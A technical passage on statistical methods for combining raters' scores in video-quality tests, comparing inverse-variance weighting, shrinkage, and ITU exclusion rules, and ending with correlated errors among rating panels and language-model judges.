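Viola and Janowski take 24 people and 160 clips as a typical laboratory test. With 159 degrees of freedom, estimating the weights adds only 1.3% to the variance, which would still be about 12% lower than with a plain average. In a pilot test with ten clips, the variance would be 21% higher than with a plain average. For an online crowd with twice the spread in noise between raters, weights could be justified after eight ratings per person.

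Several assumptions lie behind these figures, and relaxing them moves the break-even point in both directions.

The spread of 0.191 is calculated from estimated standard deviations, so estimation error widens it. If each person had rated 160 clips, estimation error alone would have produced a spread of about 0.056. Removing that error leaves a spread of 0.183, which lowers the gain to 14% and raises the break-even point to 18. Viola and Janowski also note that their data can include people whom screening should have removed, and such people widen the spread further.

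The degrees of freedom must be independent. Viola and Janowski's 160 clips are ten compressed versions of each of 16 source videos. Someone who dislikes one source may mark down all ten versions, so those ten ratings provide much less evidence about that person's noise than ten independent ratings would. If all the noise came from reactions to the sources, each rater would have about 15 degrees of freedom instead of 159, and the plain average would be the better choice.

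Occasional large errors also make variances harder to estimate. When $\nu$ is large, the loss from estimating them is roughly $(2+\kappa)/\nu$, where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis, which measures how often extreme errors occur compared with a normal distribution. For the Laplace distribution $\kappa$ is 3, so the analyst needs about two and a half times as many ratings as with normal errors to estimate the variances equally well.

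The formula assumes the weights come from other ratings, such as a rater's past work. The two-stage estimate uses the same ratings for both the weights and the scores, so a rater who makes a large error on an item also loses some weight on that item. In a large panel with normal noise, this lowers the break-even point for the laboratory spread to about 11 degrees of freedom. It doesn't help in small panels, where each rater's influence on the average distorts the variance estimates.

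### The classical results on two samples

Statisticians first studied this problem for laboratory measurements and field trials. Cochran (1954), in *The combination of estimates from different experiments*, describes an investigator who has several estimates of one quantity, each with an estimated standard error, and must choose between their arithmetic mean and a weighted mean. A year earlier, Cochran and Carroll had used sampling experiments to study the efficiency of weighting by estimated variances. *On combining independent probability samples* cites their work for this common practice and notes that the weights approach the best ones if the variance estimates approach the true variances.

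Estimating the weights more precisely requires more ratings per person. Adding people doesn't help, because even with a thousand raters, the weighted average has a variance 33% above its minimum if each rater's noise is estimated with ten degrees of freedom.

In 1959 Graybill and Deal asked when a weighted mean of two samples is better than either sample's mean alone, whatever the true variances are. For normal data, both samples must have at least 11 observations, or one must have ten and the other at least 19 (Hedayat, Sinha and Nie, 2018, *Revisiting a General Pattern of Domination Using the Graybill–Deal Estimator*). Graybill and Deal had required at least 11 in both, and *Performance of the Graybill-Deal Estimator via Pitman Closeness Criterion* credits the second option to a later correction.

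The hardest case is a good rater combined with a very poor one. Let $r=\sigma_1^2/\sigma_2^2$ be tiny, so that rater 2's best weight is about $r$. The estimated weight is about $rF$, where $F$ is the relative error in rater 1's variance estimate divided by the relative error in rater 2's, each measured as estimate over truth. Ignoring terms in $r^2$, the combined variance is

$$\sigma_1^2\big(1-2rF+rF^2\big)$$

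Rater 2 therefore helps on average only if $E[F^2]$ is less than twice $E[F]$. For normal data, this becomes

$$2\nu_1(\nu_2-4) \ge (\nu_1+2)\,\nu_2$$

where equality is also good enough. With equal degrees of freedom, the smallest value that works is ten, which corresponds to 11 observations. Since either rater could be the poor one, the inequality must also hold with the subscripts exchanged. Nine and 18 degrees of freedom just satisfy both versions.

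In 1977, Norwood and Hinkelmann extended the result from two samples to any number, and Hedayat and colleagues show that the same condition applies to regressions that share a coefficient. If every group has at least ten degrees of freedom, the weighted combination of all the groups is better than that of any subset. When this condition holds and the errors are independent, an analyst has no reason to drop a rater merely for being noisy.

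Graybill and Deal compared the weighted mean with each sample alone, so their condition doesn't show that weighting beats a plain average. For two raters with nine degrees of freedom each, weighting beats the plain average only if one rater's noise variance is nearly twice the other's or more.

Whether estimated weights are the better choice also depends on how one measures accuracy. *Closer Estimators of a Common Mean in the Sense of Pitman* (Kubokawa, 1989) uses Pitman's criterion, which compares two estimates by how often each is closer to the truth. By that standard, about five observations per sample are enough for the Graybill–Deal estimate to beat a single sample's mean. Estimated weights usually help even in small samples, but the occasional very bad weight causes most of the variance. Someone combining thousands of scores may tolerate a few bad results, but someone making a single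 important decision may not.

Better variance estimates can make weighting more efficient. *Estimating the Common Mean of Possibly Different Normal Populations* (1980), a simulation study, compared maximum likelihood with weights based on modified variance estimates. The modified version was substantially more efficient when there were few observations per population and the variances differed by a small to moderate amount. Most rating panels with short tables meet both conditions.

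Grafström, Prentius and Ranlund (2026) warn in *The inverse-variance trap* that when data are skewed, estimated inverse-variance weights can bias a combined survey estimate downwards. When a few large values determine both the mean and the variance, a sample that happens to miss them has a low mean and a low estimated variance, so it gets too much weight. For ratings, subtracting each rater's bias removes most of this link between the mean and the estimated variance, but the ends of the scale can restore it. A generous viewer who gives many clips the top mark looks more precise than they are, because the scale cuts off some of their upward errors.

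### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists face the same choice when they average forecasts, and equal weights have been hard to beat. Stock and Watson compared weighting schemes in 2004 and found that the best were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data (described in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, 2017). They named this the forecast combination puzzle, which they defined as "the repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods" (quoted in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, 2015).

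The main explanation is estimation error. Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that if the best weights are close to equal, a simple average can be more accurate than a combination with estimated weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* adds that an estimated weight is often further from the best weight than the equal weight is. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, points out that this explanation works only if the best weights would improve little on equal ones. It cites Elliott's 2011 calculations of the largest possible gains, which are often too small to make up for the estimation error.

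Forecasters usually have a harder estimation problem than people who combine ratings. Their errors tend to be correlated, because a recession surprises everyone, so the best weights depend on every covariance as well as every variance. With $I$ forecasters, $n$ past periods, and unbiased normal errors that are independent from one period to the next, estimating the full covariance matrix multiplies the minimum variance by

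$$\frac{n-1}{n-I}$$

For 24 forecasters and 20 years of quarterly data, this is 79/56, an increase of 41%. If the errors were independent and the analyst estimated only the variances, the increase would be under 3%. The puzzle is therefore weaker evidence against inverse-variance weights for raters than against full covariance weights for forecasters.

Changing conditions are another explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* cites work by Hendry and Clements showing that weights tuned to past data can do worse than a simple average when the economy shifts and all the forecasting models are wrong. Similarly, a tired or bored rater may be noisier this month than last, which makes weights from old ratings less reliable than their degrees of freedom suggest.

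The tests used to compare forecasts may explain part of the puzzle. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that the usual tests of forecast accuracy cannot detect a difference between estimated and equal weights when forecasters fit the individual models first and the weights afterwards, as is standard. Variation from the fitted models can easily hide even a large difference due to the weights. If so, many of the ties that make up the puzzle are weak evidence that the two kinds of weights are equally accurate. Ratings have a similar problem, since the noise in a new rating hides most of the improvement in the combined score.

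Equal weights are optimal when all forecast errors have the same variance and every pair has the same covariance, which is the standard case given in *Forecast combinations*. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the analysis to forecasts that are whole probability distributions. If all the forecasters perform equally well on average, the best weights are those that maximise the expected disagreement in the combination, and under a further assumption these weights are equal. The paper calls equal performance "arguably a plausible default" when there is uncertainty about who is better. For raters, this default should be dropped once there is good evidence that their variances differ.

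### Testing whether the variances differ

Levene's test is a standard way to look for that evidence. The analyst takes the absolute value of every residual and compares the raters' averages using an analysis of variance, which asks whether the averages differ more than the scatter within each rater's values would lead one to expect. With $z_{ij}=|r_{ij}|$, $I$ raters and $J$ items, the statistic is

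$$W = \frac{I(J-1)}{I-1}\cdot\frac{J\sum_i(\bar z_i-\bar z)^2}{\sum_i\sum_j(z_{ij}-\bar z_i)^2}$$

If the variances are equal, $W$ is usually near 1. The analyst compares it with an F distribution with $I-1$ and $I(J-1)$ degrees of freedom. A common variant measures deviations from each rater's median instead of the mean, which makes the test more reliable for skewed data. Using absolute values rather than squares makes the test less sensitive to a few extreme errors. The F distribution is only approximate because the residuals on an item all depend on the same average, and the approximation is poor in a panel of three or four raters.

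A permutation test avoids the F distribution. The steps are:

1. Calculate the residuals and measure how widely the raters' log variances are spread.
2. Shuffle the residuals on each item at random among the people who rated it.
3. Recentre each rater's shuffled residuals at zero and measure the spread again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times, and count how often the shuffled spread is at least as large as the original.

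If the raters are equally noisy, any of them could have made any of the errors on an item, so the original spread should look like the shuffled ones. Shuffling within items keeps a rater from looking noisy just because they happened to rate clips that provoke more disagreement. When one source video appears in several versions, the analyst should shuffle each rater's residuals for all of those versions as a single block.

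A statistically significant difference in raters' noise isn't enough to justify weighting. Suppose 24 people each rate 160 clips, and their noise levels are half as spread out as in the laboratory. A good test would almost always detect the difference, but equal weights would lose only 4%, and error in estimating the weights would cancel about a third of that possible gain.

Split-half reliability measures what the decision depends on more directly. Divide the items into two random halves, estimate each rater's variance from each half, and correlate the logarithms of the two estimates. The correlation is near zero if the differences between raters are chance and near one if they are stable. Let $t$ be the variance of the true log noise variances. When $t$ is small, equal weights cost about $t$ and estimated weights about $2/\nu$, so the break-even point is near $t=2/\nu$. Each half has only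 $\nu/2$ degrees of freedom, and its log variances have a sampling variance of about $4/\nu$. The expected correlation at break-even is therefore

$$\frac{t}{t+4/\nu} = \frac{2/\nu}{2/\nu+4/\nu} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A correlation well above a third favours estimated weights, and one well below a third favours the plain average. For a typical laboratory panel with 160 independent ratings per person, the correlation should be about 0.85. With 24 raters, a correlation of a third has a standard error of about 0.19, so results near a third don't clearly favour either method. All versions of a source should go into the same half, because otherwise one strong dislike would make a rater look noisy in both halves.

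*Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)* (Pérez, Janowski and colleagues, 2021) cites recent studies for the claim that random factors explain most of the apparent differences among raters. In the paper's own experiment, people were asked to rate 110 clips ten times, preferably on different days, and 20 people finished. Even in the tenth session, everyone changed their answer on at least 10% of the clips. A few people changed their answers unusually often or rarely, but no more than one would expect from the overall distribution.

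Rater bias was mostly stable across sessions. Eight people had no session in which their bias differed significantly from their overall bias, six had one, five had two and one had three. Expertise made little visible difference. Most participants were laboratory staff, including video experts, but the combined score of the four non-experts correlated at 0.96 with the reference, about the same as for other groups of four.

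These results support treating raters as similar unless there is evidence otherwise, but they don't test whether noise variances are equal. Viola and Janowski's fit suggests they are unequal. If each of the 423 people rated about 160 clips, chance would account for less than a tenth of the variance in the log standard deviations. In a short test, however, chance differences between raters can be as large as the real ones and hide them.

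### Partial weights

An analyst can compromise between equal and full weights by shrinking each rater's estimated variance towards a typical value, and shrinking it more when the evidence is weak. Priors do this within an iterative fit, but shrinkage can also be a single step between the stages of the two-stage estimate.

Let $s_i^2$ be rater $i$'s estimated noise variance and $m$ the average of the logarithms of these estimates. The shrunken estimate is

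$$\log\tilde\sigma_i^2 = m + \rho_i\,(\log s_i^2 - m), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{t}{t+2/\nu_i}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the share of the spread in the estimates that reflects real differences. The estimate of $t$ is the variance of $\log s_i^2$ across raters minus the average of $2/\nu_i$, or zero if that difference is negative. An estimate of zero gives every rater the same weight.

When all raters have rated the same number of items, the weights are proportional to $1/s_i^{2\rho}$. Near the break-even point, $\rho$ is about one half, so the weights are close to $1/s_i$. These weights would differ too little between raters if the variances were known, but they are a good compromise here, where the variances are estimated. A rater whose estimated variance is four times the typical one gets about half the typical weight instead of a quarter.

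The table shows the variance of the combined score as a multiple of its minimum, for a large panel with the laboratory spread and normal noise. It uses the exact sampling variance of $\log s_i^2$, which is larger than $2/\nu$ when $\nu$ is small.

| Degrees of freedom | $\rho$ | Equal weights | Full weights | Partial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.16 | 3.00 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
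| 17 | 0.54 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 159 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Partial weights are at least as good as both alternatives in every row. They help most near the break-even point, where they remove about half of the excess variance. With 159 degrees of freedom, shrinking the weights makes almost no difference. With five, the gain over a plain average is only about 3%, which may not justify the extra work.

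The method suits tables in which people have rated different numbers of items. A newcomer with six ratings gets close to the typical weight, while a veteran with 500 gets a weight based almost entirely on their own record. The logarithm of an estimated variance is too low by about $1/\nu_i$ on average, which would make newcomers look slightly too precise, so the analyst should first add $1/\nu_i$ to each logarithm.

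Variances estimated from repeated ratings need a different adjustment, because they leave out a person's stable reactions to particular clips. *Correction for bias in meta‐analysis of little‐replicated studies* describes the same structure in random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that each study has its own true effect and adds the variance between studies to each study's error variance before weighting.

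The data from Pérez and colleagues give a rough estimate of the equivalent constant. One person's scores from a single session differed from the group's averages by about 0.75 points (root mean square), and averaging four or five sessions reduced this only to about 0.6. After allowing for rater bias and for noise in the group's averages, this implies a variance of about 0.26 for inconsistency and 0.2 for stable reactions. If one person's inconsistency has a variance of 0.13 and another's 0.52, weights based on repeats alone would give the first person four times the weight of the second. Adding the 0.2 for stable reactions to both variances reduces this to about 2.2 times.

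A small panel cannot estimate $t$ from its own ratings, because three or four variances are too few to show how widely variances spread, but the analyst can borrow a value from similar tests. For laboratory video ratings, Viola and Janowski's fit gives $t\approx 0.146$, or about 0.13 after removing the estimated effect of chance. With four viewers and 20 clips, the lower figure gives $\rho\approx 0.56$. For a small panel, the analyst should use variances from Grubbs's correction where that gives usable values, because uncorrected residual variances already pull the weights towards equality and shrinking them would do so again.

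## Down-weighting noisy raters or excluding them

Many researchers remove noisy raters and take a plain average of the rest. This is a crude form of weighting, in which a rater's weight is either zero or the same as that of every other rater kept.

Suppose a panel has $I$ raters with independent errors, and everyone except rater $k$ has an average noise variance of $\bar\sigma^2$. The plain average has a variance of $[(I-1)\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_k^2]/I^2$ with rater $k$ and $\bar\sigma^2/(I-1)$ without. Dropping rater $k$ therefore helps only if

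$$\sigma_k^2 > \Big(2+\frac{1}{I-1}\Big)\bar\sigma^2$$

In a panel of 24 equally weighted raters, a rater's noise variance must be slightly more than twice the others' before dropping them makes the average more precise. Only about one rater in 50 from the typical laboratory distribution is that noisy, so even perfect screening would rarely improve an ordinary panel. In the standard panel, with noise variances of 1, 4 and 9, the best exclusion is to keep only rater 1, which gives a variance of 1.00, while inverse-variance weighting of all three raters gives 0.73.

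Exclusion is more useful against raters who answer at random or whose scores have been mixed up by a software fault. Video-quality tests are well suited to comparing exclusion with weighting, because the ITU has standardised both.

### The BT.500 and P.910 rules

ITU (2023) describes a counting rule in Recommendation BT.500, its standard for judging television pictures:

1. For each clip, calculate the mean score, the standard deviation $S$ and the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the square of their average square. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.
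2. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, mark every score at least $2S$ from the mean. Otherwise, mark only scores at least $\sqrt{20}\,S$ away, or about $4.5S$.
3. For each rater, count the marked scores above the mean ($P$) and below it ($Q$).
4. Exclude the rater if $P+Q$ is more than 5% of their scores and $|P-Q|/(P+Q)$ is less than 0.3.

The last condition protects raters who are merely strict or generous. A rater stays if at least 65% of their marked scores are on the same side of the mean.

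The ITU advises using this rule only once per experiment, and only with relatively few raters (say, fewer than 20), all of them non-experts. No score in a panel that small can reach the $\sqrt{20}$ threshold (about 4.47), because a score in a group of $N$ can be at most $(N-1)/\sqrt N$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 4.25 for 20 people. If 19 viewers give a clip a 4 and the twentieth gives it a 1, the rule doesn't mark the 1. A panel needs at least 22 people before any score can cross this threshold.

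*Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Saupe, 2025) describes a correlation rule from an annex to the 2023 edition of Recommendation P.910. The analyst correlates each rater's scores with the panel's mean scores and removes the rater with the lowest correlation if it is below 0.75. The analyst then recalculates the means and repeats until every remaining correlation is at least 0.75. A constant bias doesn't affect a correlation, so this rule also doesn't remove raters for being strict or generous.

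The threshold's severity depends on the items. If the panel's mean is close to the truth and the true item values have a standard deviation of $\tau$, rater $i$'s correlation is about

$$\rho_i \approx \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}}$$

which is below 0.75 when $\sigma_i$ exceeds $0.88\tau$. For clips spread evenly from 1 to 5, $\tau$ is about 1.15, and the rule removes raters whose noise standard deviation is above roughly 1.0. That is close to the break-even point for a panel of 24, and fewer than one typical laboratory rater in 100 is above it. For clips spread evenly from 2 to 4, the limit falls to about 0.5, and nine in ten of the same raters start below 0.75.

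Correlation rules for excluding raters vary. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) uses rank correlation to compare each rater with the average of the others, and sets the threshold at 0.7. BT.500 uses a threshold of 0.7 or 0.85, but lowers it to one standard deviation below the panel's average correlation when the panel agrees poorly. The lower threshold avoids excluding everyone, but it still removes about one rater in six if the correlations follow a bell curve.

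### Results from real panels

Li and colleagues compared exclusion with their alternating algorithm, which estimates biases and inverse-variance weights together, on 22 public datasets. To measure how well each method's model fitted the ratings, they used the Bayesian information criterion per rating,

$$\frac{k\log n - 2L}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of ratings, $k$ the number of parameters and $L$ the log-likelihood. Lower is better. They also calculated the width of the 95% confidence intervals for the item values. Averaged over the 22 datasets, the results were:

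| Method | Criterion per rating | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.92 | 0.65 |
| BT.500 exclusion | 2.88 | 0.66 |
| Bias removal, then BT.500 exclusion | 2.66 | 0.59 |
| Weighting with bias removal | 2.52 | 0.54 |

Weighting had the best fit and the narrowest intervals on every dataset. But bias removal and exclusion together achieved nearly two thirds of its improvement in fit over the plain average, and exclusion alone contributed little. The models also differ in more than their weights, because the weighting model has a noise level for each rater, while the others have a noise level for each clip. Exclusion sometimes widened the intervals because it leaves fewer scores to average. These figures don't show which item values were most accurate, because nobody knows the true values for these clips.

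In one of the datasets, from Netflix, a software fault had shuffled four raters' scores among the clips. All four raters had enough out-of-range scores to meet the 5% condition, but BT.500 excluded only three, because too many of the fourth's out-of-range scores were on the same side of the range to meet the 30% condition. The weighting model estimated very high noise levels for all four and therefore gave them little weight.

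Li and colleagues then deliberately shuffled some raters' scores in a corrected version of the Netflix data and in another video dataset. As they shuffled the scores of more raters, the weighted scores changed much less than those from the plain average or from exclusion, which removed only some of the shuffled raters. They then fixed the number of affected raters at ten and shuffled a growing share of their scores. The other methods' errors grew roughly in proportion to that share, while the error from weighting grew slowly and then levelled off.

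All the methods gave very similar scores in ordinary laboratory tests, but their scores diverged in a crowdsourced Netflix pre-test with about 20 ratings per clip. The full test had 1,859 clips with about 290 ratings each. Li and colleagues compared scores from a random 10% of these ratings with scores from the full data. The two agreed best with weighting and worst with BT.500 exclusion. Weighting also gave the most consistent scores overall across laboratories in an older study in which four laboratories rated each set of clips. Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, though, because a method could repeat the same error in every sample.

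### Simulations with known true values

Viola and Janowski avoided this problem by simulating the ratings. Each simulated test had 24 raters and 160 clips, a typical size for a laboratory test, with half the clips compressed by one codec (compression method) and half by another. They shuffled the scores of up to ten raters, varying the probability that any one score was shuffled, and compared each method's estimated item values with the true ones. They ran the tests with typical laboratory raters and again with unusually precise ones, who had almost no bias and a noise standard deviation of about 0.36.

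When raters were typical and ten of them had all their scores shuffled, the plain average had a root mean squared error of 0.521 points. BT.500 exclusion kept the error to at most 0.266. Weighting and correlation screening performed about equally well, and both did better than BT.500. Their errors grew noticeably only when ten raters were affected. With precise raters, the error reached 0.530 for the plain average and 0.218 for BT.500, but hardly changed for the other two methods.

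Most of the plain average's error comes from compressing the scale. A shuffled score is as likely to belong to a good clip as to a bad one, so ten shuffled raters out of 24 pull every clip's average about 42% of the way towards the overall mean. If the true values are spread evenly from 1 to 5, this alone produces an error of about 0.48. Compression barely changes the clips' order, which is why the correlation between estimated and true values stayed above 0.95 even without screening. Weighting reduces this pull. In such a test, a shuffled rater's error variance would be about seven times a typical rater's, so correct weights would give the ten shuffled raters only 9% of the total weight.

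In the precise panels, BT.500 detected a single shuffled rater only about 90% of the time, and its detection rate dipped when there were four. Viola and Janowski attribute the dip to the kurtosis test. In a simplified case, four people give a clip the same wrong score and the other 20 agree on the right one. The kurtosis is then 4.2, so the threshold is $\sqrt{20}S$, which the wrong scores can't reach. With five wrong scores, the kurtosis is 3.1 and the threshold drops to $2S$. Five identical wrong scores fall just short of it, at about $1.9S$ from the mean, but if the wrong scores differ, the furthest ones can cross it.

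Detection fell again with nine or more shuffled raters, and with 17 the rule caught nobody. Scores spread evenly over the scale have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.15. The rule would then mark only scores at least 2.3 points from the mean, but no score on the form is more than two points from 3.

Correlation screening caught every fully shuffled rater, even when they were the majority, and almost never removed a good one. The rule removes one rater at a time, which matters here. With 20 of 24 raters shuffled and clips spread evenly over the scale, a typical honest rater's correlation with the panel's mean would start at only about 0.57. Removing everyone below 0.75 at once would therefore empty the panel. But the shuffled raters start at about 0.17, so the rule removes them first, which raises the honest raters' correlations.

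The correlation rule did much worse in Saupe's simulations. He simulated 30 raters and 20 images from a large collection of photographs, added five raters who answered at random, and repeated this 250 times. He measured each method's error against the true values and against the method's own scores from before the random raters were added. In a harsher test, an optimiser with access to the true values chose the five extra raters' scores to do as much damage as possible.

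| Method | Change after adding random raters | Error against true values | Error under optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation rule (P.910) | 0.018 | 0.287 | 1.582 |
| Weighting | 0.042 | 0.124 | 0.351 |
| Counting rule (BT.500) | 0.102 | 0.143 | 0.373 |

With random raters, the correlation rule's scores changed the least but were also the least accurate, because the rule had wrongly removed many reliable raters. Li and colleagues' shuffling tests can mislead in the same way, because they measured only how much each method's own scores changed. However, weighting also did better than BT.500 when Viola and Janowski compared scores with true values.

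Different items are a likely reason the two simulations gave different results for correlation screening. Viola and Janowski's clips range from heavily compressed to nearly perfect. The formula for $\rho_i$ shows that a threshold of 0.75 is far too strict if a set of photographs covers a narrower range of quality. Saupe also suggests that a lower threshold might help, since P.910 recommends 0.75 for entertainment video. Both simulations generate ratings from the additive model that the weighting method fits, which gives weighting an advantage it might not have with real people.

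Weighting was also vulnerable to the optimised attack. With whole-number scores, it did only slightly better than no screening, which had an error of 0.372. When the attackers could give scores between whole numbers, one of them ended up with all the weight in 245 of 250 runs. Iterative reweighting is prone to this collapse, and the reference code in BT.500 does little to prevent it, since its only safeguard is to add $10^{-8}$ to each variance. A simple exclusion rule did better against the whole-number attack, with an error of 0.212. It standardises the scores on each item and removes anyone whose average absolute distance from the mean exceeds one standard deviation. Few laboratory panels face attackers who know the true values, but manipulation is a greater risk on a website with open registration.

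### Choosing between them

Exclusion is most wasteful when only part of a rater's work is bad. Shuffling a share $p$ of someone's scores multiplies their correlation with the true values by $1-p$. For a typical laboratory rater and clips spread evenly from 1 to 5, that correlation is about 0.87 before any shuffling, so the P.910 rule removes the rater once about 14% of their scores are shuffled, and discards the 86% that are sound. More data is wasted when many raters are affected. If ten of 24 raters have twice the noise variance of the others, dropping all ten gives an average with 21% more variance than weighting all 24 equally, whereas correct weights give 11% less than equal weighting.

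A single weight per rater handles faults confined to one session poorly, because it also down-weights the rater's good sessions. If the analyst can identify the bad session, removing only that session is better. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026), which describes a dataset of rated face images, excluded one participant and three sessions for inconsistency. A later check removed 894 individual ratings, 0.125% of the total, and no more participants.

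Some raters should be excluded entirely. *Subject Screening* (Pinson, 2015) gives examples such as people who reverse the scale or rate every clip "excellent". Weighting handles the second case badly. If someone gives every clip the same score, their errors after bias removal have a variance of $\tau^2$, the variance of the true values. This person would get about a third of a typical rater's weight if the clips were spread evenly from 1 to 5, but about a quarter more than a typical rater if they were spread from 2 to 4, despite contributing no information. An analyst should look for such people before calculating any weights.

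Pinson also reports that many psychologists object to removing anyone who understood the task, because unexplained disagreement may be genuine and discarding people can look like doctoring the data. Pinson calls the thresholds "essentially educated guesses". A correlation threshold as low as 0.30 would probably remove only people who had misunderstood the task. Weighting needs no threshold, but it also reduces the influence of people who disagree with the panel, so the same objection applies to it.

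Weighting changes the item values but not the individual scores, so it does not help later analysis that needs the raw scores, such as an ordinary t-test. Viola and Janowski tested for a difference of 0.074 points between two codecs. With no shuffled scores, the t-test detected the difference 78% of the time. When all the scores from ten raters were shuffled, the detection rate fell to 20% without screening, 36% after BT.500 exclusion and about 60% after correlation screening. They recommend correlation screening for such tests, and weighting for researchers who don't want to lose large amounts of data to localised errors.

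A weighted test is possible but takes more work. The analyst calculates each rater's average difference between the two codecs, takes the inverse-variance weighted mean of those differences, and derives its standard error from the rater variances.

Standard errors need similar care. In Viola and Janowski's simulations, weighting did not narrow the reported standard errors, which grew with shuffling about as much as they did without screening, even though the item values stayed accurate. A standard error based on the scatter of a clip's scores counts a shuffled score as fully as any other. Li and colleagues offer two interval formulas that show the difference:

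$$\hat\theta_j \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\hat\sigma_i^2}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat\theta_j \pm \frac{1.96\,s_j}{\sqrt I}$$

Here $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the residuals on clip $j$. On the Netflix data with four shuffled raters, the intervals averaged 0.44 points wide with the formula based on rater variances and 0.57 with the one based on each clip's scatter. BT.500 uses the clip's scatter, but its written instructions divide twice by the square root of the number of raters when they should divide only once, which would make the intervals nearly five times too narrow for a panel of 24.

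These complications matter less to researchers who need only one score per item. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Banding Artifacts on Compressed Videos* (2025), for example, uses the weighted scores as the ground truth for its video database. For studies that do exclude people, Pinson recommends giving the reason for each exclusion. If many people are excluded, Pinson also recommends analysing the data with and without them and reporting any conclusions that change.

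## Correlated errors, shared bias and noise that depends on the item

Weighting and exclusion both rely on how far a rater's scores are from the rest of the panel's. That distance measures the rater's noise only if raters' errors are independent, each rater is equally noisy on every item, and everyone uses the scale the same way. When these assumptions fail, less accurate raters can get the largest weights.

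### Raters who share errors

Suppose five unbiased raters each have a noise variance of 1. Raters 4 and 5 err independently, but raters 1, 2 and 3 trained together and tend to make the same mistakes, so the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the plain average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by 25:

$$\frac{5 + 6\times 0.8}{25} = 0.392$$

Five independent raters would have achieved 0.2. If $\bar\varepsilon_j$ is the average error on item $j$, a rater's residual variance is

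$$\mathrm{Var}(r_{ij}) = \sigma_i^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_{ij},\bar\varepsilon_j) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar\varepsilon_j)$$

The covariance is 0.52 for raters 1 to 3 and 0.2 for raters 4 and 5, so the residual variances are 0.35 and 0.99. All five are equally noisy, but the trio looks nearly three times as precise because its common errors pull the average towards its own scores. Inverse-variance weights then favour the trio:

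| Weights | Raters 1 to 3, each | Raters 4 and 5, each | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| From residual variances | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| From residual variances with Grubbs's correction | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| From the alternating algorithm | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Best possible | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Methods that improve the weights when errors are independent make them worse here. The usual formula for the variance of a weighted mean is one over the sum of the inverse variances. With the uncorrected residual variances, it gives 0.095 when the true variance is 0.59, so the confidence intervals would be about two and a half times too narrow.

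Correlations between residuals can reveal the problem. The residuals on an item sum to zero, so if $I$ equally noisy raters err independently, the residuals of any two correlate at $-1/(I-1)$. That is −0.25 for five raters, but the correlation within the trio is +0.43.

An analyst can't tell from the residuals which raters are at fault, though. Suppose the trio agrees because its members are close to the truth, while raters 4 and 5 share a source of error. The trio would then have independent errors with variance 0.2, while raters 4 and 5 would have error variances of 1.8 and a covariance of 0.8. Every pair of raters would disagree exactly as much as before. But the trio should get 95% of the total weight in this case and 37% in the original one, so the analyst needs evidence from outside the table, such as items with known values, to choose between them.

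### Generalised least squares

If the analyst knows the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the raters' errors, Aitken's theorem gives the best weights for an item:

$$u = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\min} = \frac{1}{\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. For a group of $m$ equally noisy raters whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other and none with anyone else's, each member's weight is proportional to

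$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}$$

Each rater in the trio therefore gets a weight of 1/2.6, or 0.38, if raters 4 and 5 each get a weight of 1. Together the three are worth 1.15 independent raters.

When raters' errors are correlated, some of the optimal weights can be negative. If two raters have noise variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, and the combined score has a variance of 0.80, compared with 1 for the better rater alone. The noisier rater's score contains information about the error they share, and the negative weight subtracts some of that error. This works only if the assumed correlation is accurate. If the errors were actually independent, the same weights would give a variance of 2.2.

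The full covariance matrix is hard to estimate. A panel of 24 raters has 24 variances and 276 covariances, and the residuals can't determine them all, because they sum to zero on every item and their covariance matrix therefore has no inverse. Items with known values solve that problem, but the analyst needs many of them. When $I$ raters are combined using a covariance matrix estimated from $n$ such items, the formula for combining forecasts puts the variance at $(n-1)/(n-I)$ times the minimum. For 24 raters, the variance would be 17% above the minimum with 160 items and 2.4 times the minimum with 40. With fewer items than raters, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

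Knowing which raters have correlated errors is often enough, without estimating the correlations. If the analyst first averages the trio's scores and then gives that average, rater 4 and rater 5 equal weight, the variance is 0.319, which is almost the lowest possible.

### Language models as judges

Researchers often use several language models to judge the output of other models, and they can measure the dependence between the judges directly when trusted answers exist. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

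$$I_{\text{eff}} = \frac{I}{1+(I-1)\bar\rho}$$

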